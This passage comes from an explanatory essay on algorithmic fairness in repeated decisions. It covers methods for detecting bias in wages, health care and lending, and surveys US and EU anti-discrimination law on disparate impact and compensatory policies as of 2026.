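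Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, point out that these shares can change because workers respond to how employers hire. If the employer's rule gives B more reason to acquire skills, the shares may become equal, which would remove the conflict. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) makes a similar point about lending and other repeated decisions, which can move a population towards states where the decision-maker gives up less to be fair.

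Somerstep and colleagues define "equality of treatment" as equal hiring rates, equal error rates and equally reliable decisions across groups in the long run. Unlike the fair-decision criterion, it lets the employer use a different rule for each group. Their "equality of responses" requires the groups to have equal shares of productive workers, so it is a kind of fair-state criterion.

Equal treatment and equal states provably can't both hold in a hiring model where the employer sets only one threshold for each group. In this model, a worker's test result depends on her productivity and not on her group, and everyone hired gets the same wage. One group, B, either starts with less skill or pays more to improve, but not both. If both groups face the same threshold, B stays less productive. To close the gap, the employer has to set a different threshold for B, but the share of productive workers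 who pass then differs between the groups.

With several skills, the employer has more freedom because it can choose how much weight to give each skill in each group. Some skills, such as programming, can improve with study, and others are fixed. The weights on learnable skills affect how hard people study, so the employer can use them to make the groups equally productive. The weights on fixed skills affect who gets hired without changing anyone's effort, so the employer can use them to equalise hiring and error rates. Somerstep and colleagues prove that many policies achieve both kinds of equality if there are enough skills of each type. If there are too few, there may be no such policy.

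The proof assumes that skills follow a normal distribution, that the cost of improving rises with the square of the effort, and that B has only one of the two disadvantages. In a simulation with both disadvantages, their algorithm came close to equality on workers it had not trained on, which suggests that the last assumption isn't essential. The need to know how workers respond is harder to avoid. The employer has to know what it costs members of each group to improve, and the algorithm needs a way to find the best policy for any given set of penalties, which Somerstep and colleagues call a strong assumption.

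They describe the result as reform without unequal treatment. That is true of group averages, but two applicants with identical test results can still have different chances of being hired because the employer weights their skills differently. Someone who defends equal treatment of individuals would reject the policy for the same reason they would reject any other compensatory policy.

The equality also comes only after older workers have retired and new ones have responded to the hiring rule. Somerstep and colleagues consider only the labour force that results, and they set no limit on unfairness before then. Even with equal productivity and equal hiring, B's members are still worse off if they pay more to gain the same skills, because they earn the same wage.

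## Whether bias in the environment can be detected

According to Deng and colleagues, whether the training office should keep compensating group B once its skill matches A's depends on how employers treat the two groups. The office usually has to infer this treatment from past records alone.

### Comparing people in the same state

The office wants to know the direct effect of group membership on pay, but nobody can observe what B's members would earn at A's rate. Deng and colleagues prove, in their Theorem 3, that under certain assumptions the office can calculate the effect from ordinary averages:

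NDE(R) = Σ (E[R | z₁, s, a] − E[R | z₀, s, a]) × P(s, a | z₀)

Here z₁ is group A, z₀ is group B, s is a state and a is a decision. For each combination of state and decision, the office subtracts B's average reward from A's and multiplies the difference by the share of B's members in that combination. It then adds up the results. To look for a biased transition, it does the same with the next state in place of the reward.

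Suppose everyone gets one unit of training, 60% of B has a skill of 6 and 40% has a skill of 10. A's members earn 6 and 10 at those levels and B's earn 4.8 and 8. The differences are 1.2 and 2, so the direct effect is

0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.52

The proof assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both the reward and a person's group, state or decision. The formula also requires members of A in every state where B has members. When A's skills ran from 9 to 11 and B's from 5 to 7, the office would have had no members of A and B with the same skill to compare.

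Deng and colleagues tested the formula in Allocation, their simulation of a city sending resources to two sites. Each group had a setting that controlled its advantage in rewards. They gave each setting eight values, which made 64 environments, and then built another 64 in which the settings controlled transitions instead. The formula's estimates were close to zero where the two settings were equal and grew as the settings moved apart. The estimates followed the same pattern in the lending simulation.

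These conditions were easy because the program had access to the whole state and both groups started in the same state, so there were many comparable people. Deng and colleagues present the results as coloured grids without error rates, which makes it hard to judge how small a bias the formula can detect.

### The link to wage gaps

Economists have long used a similar calculation, the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to study differences in pay. They fit a straight line for each group, pay = c + β × skill, and split the gap between the groups' average pay into two parts:

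explained = β₁ × (A's average skill − B's average skill)

unexplained = c₁ − c₀ + (β₁ − β₀) × B's average skill

At the start of the biased running example, both c's are zero, β₁ is 1 and β₀ is 0.8. The explained part is 4 and the unexplained part is 1.2, as they were under Deng and colleagues' definitions. With the straight lines, an economist can also estimate what A's members would earn at a skill of 6, even if none of them has so little skill. That estimate relies on the assumption that pay rises at the same rate at that skill level too.

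People often read the unexplained part of a wage gap as discrimination. Huber (2015), in *Causal Pitfalls in the Decomposition of Wage Gaps*, argues that this reading relies on a causal model that is probably too simple. Skill, education and occupation are all determined after birth, so group membership can affect them, as can other factors that affect pay. Comparing people with equal skill can then distort the estimate of discrimination.

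For example, suppose half of group A and half of group B are highly motivated, and motivation adds 4 to anyone's pay. A's schools are good, so everyone in A reaches a skill of 10. B's schools are poor, so only its motivated members reach 10. At that skill, employers pay A's members 10 and B's members 8, plus 4 if they are motivated. A's members average 12 because half of them are motivated, and B's also average 12 because all of them are. Comparing these averages therefore shows no bias, although employers underpay each of these B members by 2.

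Huber and Solovyeva (2020), in *On the Sensitivity of Wage Gap Decompositions*, explain when the unexplained part of a wage gap equals the direct effect of group membership. Group membership must be as good as random, and the recorded characteristics must be as good as random within each group. Pay must also depend linearly on those characteristics. Methods that reweight people instead of fitting lines don't require linearity, but they need comparable members of both groups. According to IZA World of Labor's *Identifying and measuring economic discrimination*, nobody can test the assumptions behind such decompositions.

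Huber and Solovyeva applied five methods to the same American survey, which covered 6,658 people aged 35 to 43 in 2000. The gaps are in log points, so a gap of 0.299 means men earned roughly 35% more per hour.

| Method | Total gap | Unexplained part | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 0.299 | 0.215 | 72% |
| Reweighting | 0.293 | 0.184 | 63% |
| Reweighting, adjusted for family background | 0.264 | 0.171 | 65% |
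| Also adjusted for who works, using recorded traits | 0.365 | 0.273 | 75% |
| Also adjusted for who works, using number of children | 0.137 | 0.151 | 110% |

The last estimates are too imprecise to be useful. In the other four, most of the gap is unexplained, but the unexplained part ranges from 0.171 to 0.273. An office that set its compensation by these figures would give over 50% more under one method than under another.

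### Biases that cancel out

A zero estimate doesn't prove that the environment is fair. Suppose half of B has a skill of 6 and half has a skill of 10, and employers overpay the first half by 1 and underpay the second half by 1. The direct effect is

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0

Deng and colleagues prove that a nonzero direct effect means the environment is biased, but not that a zero effect means it is fair. Their planner nevertheless uses the estimated effect to decide whether the environment is fair. Here it would start treating the groups alike once everyone had reached a skill of 10, the level at which employers underpay B. An auditor can avoid this mistake by reporting the difference at each skill level as well as the average.

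The formula also gives no weight to states that B's members haven't reached. If employers pay B fairly up to a skill of 10 but pay nothing for any skill above that, the estimate is zero as long as nobody in B has more than 10. Training that raises B's skill to 12 then exposes the existing bias. The auditor has to repeat the test whenever a policy moves people into new states.

### What the records leave out

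The effect of an unrecorded part of the state can look like bias. Suppose employers pay everyone 1 per unit of skill and 1 per year of experience, but the office records only skill. Among people with a skill of 10, A's members average three years of experience and B's average one. A's members therefore earn 13 on average and B's earn 11, and the formula attributes the difference of 2 to the employers. Compensating B until pay is equal may still be justified by the aim of equal returns, but the office would have misread the cause, because the gap would close if B's members had as much experience as A's, without any change in how employers pay.

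Huber and Solovyeva checked how much such omissions matter. When they fitted straight lines, leaving out people's work histories and keeping only facts such as their current occupation raised the unexplained share from 72% to 78%. The share also rose under the three usable reweighting methods, but Huber and Solovyeva had simplified the statistical model at the same time, and that change accounted for most or all of the rise.

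Recording more variables can hide bias. If employers steer B's members into badly paid occupations, comparing people in the same occupation removes the effect of the steering from the estimate. Collischon points out in *A Research Note on the pitfalls of sample selection* that researchers have to choose their control variables according to the stage at which they think discrimination occurs. For the training office, occupation belongs in the state if the question is whether employers pay equally for the same job, but not if the question is how employers treat equally skilled people.

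### A biased measure of need

The recorded state can also be wrong for one group. Suppose supervisors rate B's members' skill as 8 when it is really 10, and employers pay 1 per rating point. Everyone with a rating of 8 earns 8, so the formula gives a bias of zero, although B's members earn 2 less than equally skilled members of A.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found a measure of this kind in American health care. Hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. The algorithm did not use race. It was meant to identify patients with complex health needs, but it predicted patients' medical costs.

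Obermeyer and colleagues examined the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. Patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

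The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. An auditor who took the score as the state and cost as the outcome would have found almost no difference between the groups. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach, and that distrust or discrimination may affect the care Black patients get.

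A biased score is a different problem from a biased reward mechanism. The score gave equally ill patients unequal chances of a place, but the study doesn't show that the programme helped Black patients less once enrolled. The remedy for a biased score is to measure need better. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained one algorithm to predict costs and another to predict active chronic conditions, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% under the first and 26.7% under the second. Neither algorithm used race, so a defender of equal treatment could accept the change. If the programme did less for Black patients than for equally ill White patients, a more accurate score would not correct that.

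The lower spending that the score reflects may still be evidence of a biased reward mechanism elsewhere. If medical care is the reward, Black patients seem to have received less of it for the same illness. Spending is a rough measure of care, though. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, and a large emergency bill does not necessarily mean good care.

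### People whose outcomes nobody sees

A bank learns whether someone repays only if it lends to her. Suppose that, among people with a credit score of 600, half of group A and half of group B have steady jobs. In A, people with steady jobs repay 90% of the time and the others 60%. In B the figures are 80% and 50%, because its members get less help from relatives when money is short. A loan officer lends to everyone in A with this score but only to members of B with steady jobs, and he doesn't record who has one. The bank's data show repayment rates of 75% for A and 80% for B. The environment therefore appears to favour B, although it makes every member of B 10 points less likely to repay than a member of A in the same job situation.

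*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that equality among the people a decision-maker accepts does not establish equality in the whole population. For example, one common measure of fairness is the acceptance rate among people who would repay a loan. If a bank calculates this rate using only the borrowers it accepted, it gets 100% for both groups, so the measure can't show a difference between them.

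A bank can try to fill in the missing outcomes with predictions. The paper shows how errors in these predictions change the measured gap in the share of people who would repay:

measured gap = true gap + r_A × e_A − r_B × e_B

where r is the share of a group that the bank refuses and e is how far it overestimates repayment among them. Suppose the bank refuses half of A and 80% of B, and 90% of the borrowers it accepts repay in both groups. Of those it refuses, 60% of A and 40% of B would have repaid. The true shares are 75% and 50%, a gap of 25 points. If the bank assumes that 60% of refused applicants would have repaid in both groups, it overestimates B by 20 points. The measured gap is then 25 − 0.8 × 20, or only 9 points.

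The paper's algorithm limits these errors by estimating them from people whom earlier policies accepted, giving more weight to those who resemble the people now refused. In partly simulated tests, it did about as well as an algorithm that had access to everyone's true outcome. But the method assumes that decisions depend only on recorded characteristics, so it would not correct for the loan officer who considered unrecorded jobs.

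Wage studies have the same difficulty because people without jobs have no wages to compare. In Huber and Solovyeva's data, 87% of men and 70% of women had worked at least 1,000 hours in the previous year. Using recorded characteristics to adjust for who worked raised the unexplained part of the wage gap from 0.171 to 0.273.

Excluding a group also leaves less data about it. Suppose pay among equally skilled people typically varies by about 3 around the average, and employers underpay B by 2. With 1,000 members of A and 10 of B at that skill, the estimated pay gap has a 95% margin of error of about 1.9, so the estimate could easily fall anywhere between 0.1 and 3.9. With 100 members of B, the margin falls to about 0.6. An auditor is therefore least able to confirm bias against a group that employers rarely hire.

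Lee and colleagues describe how lenders could collect the missing data by approving some applicants whose chance of repaying is uncertain. But in their simulations of ten quarters of lending, the methods that did this all gave similar results. The method that reduced bias most in their main test instead estimated what the lender gained or lost from each refusal. The researchers used artificial data because real records don't show what would have happened to refused applicants.

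### Whether changing only someone's race makes sense

Besides these difficulties with data, some philosophers and legal scholars object to the question itself. The direct effect is the difference between a person's pay and what it would have been if her race or sex had been different but her state and decision had stayed the same. Deng and colleagues note that a person's identity usually cannot be changed, but say researchers can still estimate the effect if their assumptions about the causal structure are right.

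Kohler-Hausmann (2019) raises a deeper objection in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. She argues that it is a mistake to treat race as something an experimenter could switch in otherwise identical people. She calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", which both describes an action and judges it. To recognise discrimination, she says, we need an account of the social practices that make up a category such as race, and a moral theory of what is fair given those practices. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) extends the criticism to methods that divide the effect of race among causal paths, as Deng and colleagues do, because those methods still begin by switching race at the top of a diagram.

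*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) restates a version of an argument that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann published in 2020. A causal model has to be modular, meaning that we can change one factor on its own and trace the effects. But if race consists partly of social norms about names, schools and jobs, we can't change it on its own. For example, if we change a graduate's race from Black to white but keep their degree from Howard University, a historically Black university, we also change what the degree means to employers.

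An auditor's result can depend on whether she counts a characteristic as part of the state or as part of belonging to a group, and she can't settle which is right by collecting more data. Suppose employers pay 8 to graduates of one college and 10 to equally skilled graduates of others, and almost everyone in group B went to that college because of B's history. If the auditor counts the college as part of the state, she compares graduates of the same college and finds no bias. If she counts it as part of belonging to B, she finds a bias of almost 2.

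One reply is to study the effect of perceived race instead of race itself. This suits correspondence studies, where a researcher can change the name from which an employer infers race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) challenge the common view that the effect of perceived race is the same as discriminatory treatment. The reply also doesn't cover every biased environment. If members of B drop out of a course because they lack childcare, their group affects their next state without anyone perceiving it.

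Others divide race into components such as skin colour, neighbourhood and dialect, and ask whether any of them causes worse treatment. Mossé and colleagues think neither reply solves the problem. They propose treating race as a summary of more detailed features, just as "red" summarises crimson and scarlet. If a bird pecks at anything red, we can truthfully say that it pecked at an object because the object was red, even though nobody can make an object red without giving it a particular shade. Likewise, race can cause worse treatment even though changing race always means changing some of the features that constitute it.

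Researchers then have to state which features they count as constituting race, and different choices lead to different verdicts. Mossé and colleagues accept this and see it as an advantage, because critics can challenge an explicit choice. In the college example, the auditor would have to say whether the college is part of group membership and defend her answer. Kohler-Hausmann could reply that the moral argument then determines the verdict, and that the causal model only records it.

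This dispute matters less for the training office. To equalise pay, the office needs to predict what B's members will earn if they get more training, which it can provide. It doesn't need to predict the effect of changing anyone's race. In a study of the gender pay gap in western Germany, Didden (2024), *Targeting Mediating Mechanisms of Social Disparities with an Interventional Effects Framework*, makes a related distinction between two approaches based on interventions and the usual division into direct and indirect effects, because they answer different questions and need different assumptions. The objection matters more when an auditor wants to hold employers responsible for the gap, because she must then defend a view of what they should have treated as the same.

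### What an auditor would need

Before relying on a finding of bias, an auditor should check whether something missing from the records could explain it. If B earns 2 less at the same skill and a year of experience is worth 1, A's members would need an average of two more years of unrecorded experience to explain the whole difference. A small survey could show whether that is plausible. She should also check that the finding holds under a different method and doesn't depend on extending a line to skill levels where one group has no members. Correspondence studies can support a finding of bias in the first stage of hiring.

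Concluding that there is no bias requires different evidence. The auditor needs the difference at each level of skill, with margins of error narrow enough to exclude any gap that would matter. She has to check the skill score against a measure that doesn't come from the same supervisors or employers, as Obermeyer and colleagues checked risk scores against blood tests and diagnoses. She also needs outcomes for some people the decision-maker would normally refuse. The most reliable method is to accept a random sample of them, but in lending, some will default and end up worse off.

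An office can act before the evidence is complete. Suppose it estimates that employers pay B between 0.8 and 1 per unit of skill. If it plans the four periods of training as if the rate were 0.9, it gives A about 1.4 of the eight units and B about 6.6. The final pay gap is then at most about 1.3 in either direction, compared with up to 2.7 if it plans for 0.8 and up to 2.4 if it plans for 1.

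## What the law lets a decision-maker do

An office that plans around a biased pay rate gives people in group B more training than people in group A because of their group membership. This is disparate treatment under American law and direct discrimination under European Union law. Both legal systems generally forbid it, whichever group benefits, but they allow different exceptions.

### How the criteria compare with legal categories

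If the fair-decision criterion means applying one rule to everyone, its closest legal counterpart is the ban on disparate treatment. The ban doesn't require the same action for people in different states, or counterfactual fairness. A bank may refuse an applicant because of her low income, even if prejudiced employers caused it.

Courts also consider motive, which the same-rule formula leaves out. A bank that scores applicants by postcode satisfies the formula, but it has still committed disparate treatment if it chose postcodes to exclude group B.

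The ban can also prevent accurate risk estimates. A score may need to take sex into account to be equally accurate for men and women, as with COMPAS. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, bars American lenders from considering race or sex when they judge creditworthiness. Similarly, in Test-Achats (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers use statistics to charge men and women different premiums.

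Disparate impact, called indirect discrimination in EU law, concerns neutral rules with unequal effects. The US Supreme Court first recognised it in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971). The company's high-school diploma and test-score requirements excluded far more Black than white workers, and it couldn't show that either requirement predicted job performance. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination (Greenberg Traurig, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*).

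Someone who sues under Title VII first has to show that a practice affects her group disproportionately. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. She can still win if the employer refused an alternative that would have served the business as well with less disparity.

This is much weaker than a demand for equal states. Suppose an employer admits workers to a training course by test score, and 60% of group A and 30% of group B get in. That difference could support a claim. But if the test predicts success on the course and no alternative works as well, the employer may keep the test even though the skill gap grows. If the employer instead admits half of each group and everyone admitted gains the same amount, group B has no claim about admission rates, even though the skill gap stays at 4. Neither doctrine requires anyone to equalise returns when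 someone else causes the difference.

### When avoiding unequal effects becomes unequal treatment

In 2003, the city of New Haven, Connecticut, tested 118 firefighters for promotion. Based on the results, no Black candidate could have been promoted immediately. The city feared a disparate-impact suit, so it discarded the results and promoted nobody. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, 17 white and one Hispanic, then sued.

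In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters who sued New Haven for discarding the results of its promotion tests. It held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment, which Title VII allows only if the employer has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. New Haven would have needed strong evidence, beyond the gap in pass rates, that the tests weren't job-related or that it had refused an equally valid test with less disparity.

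In Ricci v. DeStefano, the Supreme Court distinguished designing a test from discarding its results because of race, as New Haven had done. Before anyone takes a test, an employer may consider how to give people of every race a fair chance. The distinction is less clear when decisions repeat, because this year's results are the evidence for next year's rule. An office that redesigns its test for future applicants seems to be doing what the Court permits, while one that reranks people who have already taken the test is closer to what New Haven did.

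### Race-conscious compensation after the Harvard ruling

In Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had used race unlawfully in admissions. It applied strict scrutiny, which requires a racial classification to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The Court found the universities' goals too vague to measure. It also objected that the programmes had no logical end point and that, because places were limited, an advantage for some applicants was a disadvantage for others.

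A training office could state a more measurable goal, such as closing a four-point gap. But the Court recognised an interest in remedying only specific, identified, unlawful discrimination, not the general effects of discrimination in society. The objection about end points is also most serious where the environment is biased, because compensation then has to last as long as the bias.

An older case leaves the office some room. In City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co. (1989), the Court struck down a quota for minority-owned contractors, but Justice O'Connor wrote that a city could act if it had become a "passive participant" in racial exclusion by the local construction industry. A public office that sends trainees to employers it knows discriminate might make this argument. It would need evidence about those employers, and the Harvard ruling makes success less likely.

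The Constitution's equal protection guarantee restricts governments, but private organisations face similar limits. A law from 1866, now known as Section 1981, bars racial discrimination in contracts. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked a contest in which the Fearless Fund, an investment firm, offered $20,000 grants only to businesses owned by Black women. The court held that the contest probably violated Section 1981.

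Employers once had more freedom. Kaiser Aluminum reserved half the places in a craft training programme for Black workers, whom craft unions had long excluded. The Supreme Court upheld the plan in United Steelworkers v. Weber (1979), partly because it was temporary and still admitted white workers. The plan compensated for bias that came largely from others. The Court's later reasoning makes it doubtful that a similar plan would survive today. Since 1991, Title VII has also barred employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests.

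### American rules since April 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) argues that this liability violates the Constitution because it requires race-based policies to rebalance outcomes. The order told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. According to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order*, the order also pushed agencies to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift earlier court orders. But a president can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII.

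Several agencies then removed disparate-impact liability from their regulations under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Justice (2025) did so with effect from 10 December 2025. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). These changes matter because the Supreme Court had ruled in Alexander v. Sandoval (2001) that private plaintiffs could not enforce such regulations, which left enforcement to the government alone.

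In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on hiring practices, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Housing law has changed less. The federal housing department, HUD (2026), proposed in January to remove its disparate-impact rules and leave the question to the courts. Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) notes that disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act would survive, because the Supreme Court recognised it in *Inclusive Communities* in 2015. Mortgage lenders therefore still need to watch for unequal effects.

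For other lenders, the main change came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes most of the rules under ECOA. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), in force since 21 July 2026, removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B. The Bureau argues that the Supreme Court relied on phrases about an action's effects, such as "otherwise make available" in the Fair Housing Act, and that ECOA has no such phrase.

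Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report that supports applying Griggs to credit. They also note that punitive damages under ECOA depend partly on how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The Bureau replies that this clause may only distinguish degrees of intent. By its count, two federal appeals courts had accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA and two had assumed that such claims exist, but none had analysed the statute's wording closely.

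The same rule restricted special purpose credit programmes, which ECOA lets for-profit lenders offer to meet "special social needs". The earlier version (CFPB, 2024) allowed a programme to require all participants to share a race, national origin or sex. For-profit lenders may no longer use these characteristics, or colour, to decide who is eligible. They may still use religion, marital status, age or income from public assistance, but only with evidence that each participant would otherwise be refused credit because of that characteristic.

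Critics told the Bureau that this condition would require a lender to declare that it would otherwise break the law. The Bureau answered that a lender seeking an exception to the ban on discrimination should have to explain why it needs one.

In *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B); Special Purpose Credit Programs; Rescission* (2026), the CFPB also withdrew its 2020 advice on these programmes. It argued that courts can hold the government responsible for private discrimination that the government significantly encourages. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that seven agencies later withdrew a 2022 statement supporting the programmes.

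Two lawsuits challenge the credit rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington in May 2026. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued in Massachusetts in October. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the final brief in the first case is due on 12 January 2027, and the plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so lenders have to follow the new rule for now. Lawyers writing for the same publication predict in *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) that the lower courts will probably allow disparate-impact claims but that the Supreme Court may not.

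### Positive action in the European Union

EU law treats some compensatory measures, known as positive action, as compatible with equal treatment. The Court of Justice set a limit in Kalanke (1995), when it rejected a rule in Bremen's public service that automatically gave a woman priority over an equally qualified man wherever women were under-represented. It held that "absolute and unconditional priority" went beyond equal opportunity and imposed the result that equal opportunity was supposed to produce. The same reasoning would count against an office that used an automatic preference to enforce equal states.

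In Marschall (1997), the Court accepted a similar rule from North Rhine-Westphalia, which preferred the woman unless reasons specific to the male candidate tilted the balance in his favour. The Court reasoned that equally qualified men and women don't have equal chances, because stereotypes about women affect promotions. It therefore accepted bias in the environment as a reason to compensate, provided every candidate gets an individual assessment.

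The Court has been stricter about jobs than about training. In Abrahamsson (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could give a post to a woman over a better-qualified man. In Badeck (2000), it accepted a rule in the German state of Hesse that reserved at least half of certain training places for women. The rule gave women a chance to qualify without guaranteeing them jobs, and men could train elsewhere. It's unclear whether the Court would accept a split as unequal as the equal-pay plan's eleven to one.

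These cases all concern women in public employment. For ethnic origin, the Race Equality Directive of 2000 lets member states adopt measures to compensate for disadvantages. It doesn't give a private bank a general power to adopt its own, and it leaves unclear how far such measures may go.

### Sensitive data under the AI Act

A decision-maker has to know who belongs to which group to check whether people in different groups get different results. EU data-protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. The EU's 2024 AI Act originally let providers of high-risk AI systems use such data to detect and correct bias. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, replaced that provision with a broader Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

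Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the conditions for high-risk systems. The provider may use the data only if doing so is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not be adequate. It must also limit reuse, keep the data secure and delete it after correcting the bias. The amendment extends the permission to providers and deployers (organisations that use a system) of other AI systems. National Law Review reports that, before the amendment passed, the EU's data-protection bodies asked lawmakers to keep the strict-necessity test and define the scope clearly.

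The deletion rule makes repeated decisions harder to audit, because an auditor who has deleted the ethnic data may have to collect it again for the next check and justify doing so.

Article 4a covers only the use of data, so a bank that corrects bias by setting a different threshold for each ethnic group must still comply with the equality directives. Credit scoring and admission to vocational training are on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The main duties for those uses will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

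### One lender and three options

Suppose a for-profit bank finds that employers lay off members of B, an ethnic minority, more often than equally skilled members of A. B's members therefore miss more payments, and the bank refuses more of them. It considers three policies. The first lowers the minimum credit score from 660 to 620 for B alone. The second lowers it to 620 for anyone with a low income. The third keeps 660 for everyone and uses ethnicity only to audit the results.

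| Policy | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Lower threshold for B | Barred for this bank; unsettled for a non-profit lender | Barred without a basis in national law, and doubtful even with one |
| (b) Lower threshold for low incomes | Permitted if open to everyone; unsettled if the purpose is to favour B | Generally permitted |
| (c) Ethnicity used only to audit | Permitted within limits on data; unsettled how the bank may respond | Permitted under strict conditions |

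In the United States, the first policy is disparate treatment, and the bank can no longer protect it with a special purpose credit programme. ECOA also allows non-profit organisations to run programmes for economically disadvantaged people, and the 2026 ban does not cover those programmes. A race-based threshold could still violate Section 1981. In the EU, the Race Equality Directive covers services such as loans, and an automatic lower threshold resembles the unconditional priority that the Court rejected in Kalanke. A training programme for women would be more likely to be lawful because of Badeck.

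The CFPB confirms that American lenders may use criteria such as income or location if applicants from every group are eligible and the criteria aren't proxies. But the agency counts a neutral criterion as a proxy if the lender designed it with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on a protected characteristic. If the bank chose the income rule specifically to offset bias against B, a court might find that it had that intention. The bank would be safer if it wanted to help all low-income borrowers and could document that.

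A federal appeals court considered a similar question in 2023, when it upheld a selective Virginia high school's decision to reserve places for top students from every local middle school. Parents had argued that the school board aimed to reduce the share of Asian American students. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. The dispute arose under the Constitution, so it doesn't settle what ECOA allows. In the EU, if the income rule put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, it would need a legitimate aim and proportionate means.

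The third policy requires the bank to know applicants' ethnicity, but Regulation B generally forbids American lenders to ask. However, mortgage lenders have to record it, and any lender may collect it to test its own compliance. Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could also estimate the ethnic make-up of their applicant pool from other data. The bureau declined because it considered the guidance they would need too detailed for a regulation.

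According to Pillsbury's *US DOJ rescinds disparate impact rule*, the Attorney General recommended in July 2025 guidance that recipients of federal funding evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. Pillsbury sees a tension between this advice and the Justice Department's later rule.

The bank can defend an audit more easily than some responses to it. Suppose it finds that one item in its score predicts repayment poorly and lowers the scores of B's members. It could drop that item for all future applicants. If it instead raised the scores of B's members after seeing the results, it would be treating them differently because of their ethnicity. Ricci was an employment case, but its distinction between designing a test and adjusting the results later suggests similar caution in lending.

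### Whether the law should allow compensation for others' bias

The CFPB's main argument against race-based programmes is that they discriminate against the people they exclude. If low income keeps someone from getting credit, it says, a lender should base the programme on income. It also finds that fifty years of anti-discrimination law have changed the market, and that nobody has identified a credit market where, without these programmes, people would be unable to get credit because of their race. On this view, victims of biased employers have a claim against those employers, and a bank's other customers should not bear the cost.

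Supporters of targeted programmes reply that neutral policies leave the effects of past exclusion in place. One commenter on the rule told the CFPB that only 2% of $120 billion in federally subsidised new housing went to non-white Americans between 1934 and 1962. Others said that the best way to reach excluded groups is to target them directly. In *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance argues that such programmes serve ECOA's purpose of equal credit opportunity. Some opponents of the rule distinguish credit from college places, because a loan to one applicant need not mean a refusal for another.

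The two sides understand "because of race" differently. The CFPB counts a refusal only if race itself is the lender's reason, while supporters of targeted programmes also count refusals based on low income that results from earlier discrimination. For an inherited gap in income, an income-based rule may be a reasonable compromise. It works less well for the bank in the example, because B's members are more likely to lose their jobs than members of A with the same income. But lending more to B wouldn't prevent the layoffs, and borrowers who lost their jobs could default. Even someone who thinks the bank should compensate B might therefore prefer that it let laid-off borrowers in both groups postpone payments on the same terms.
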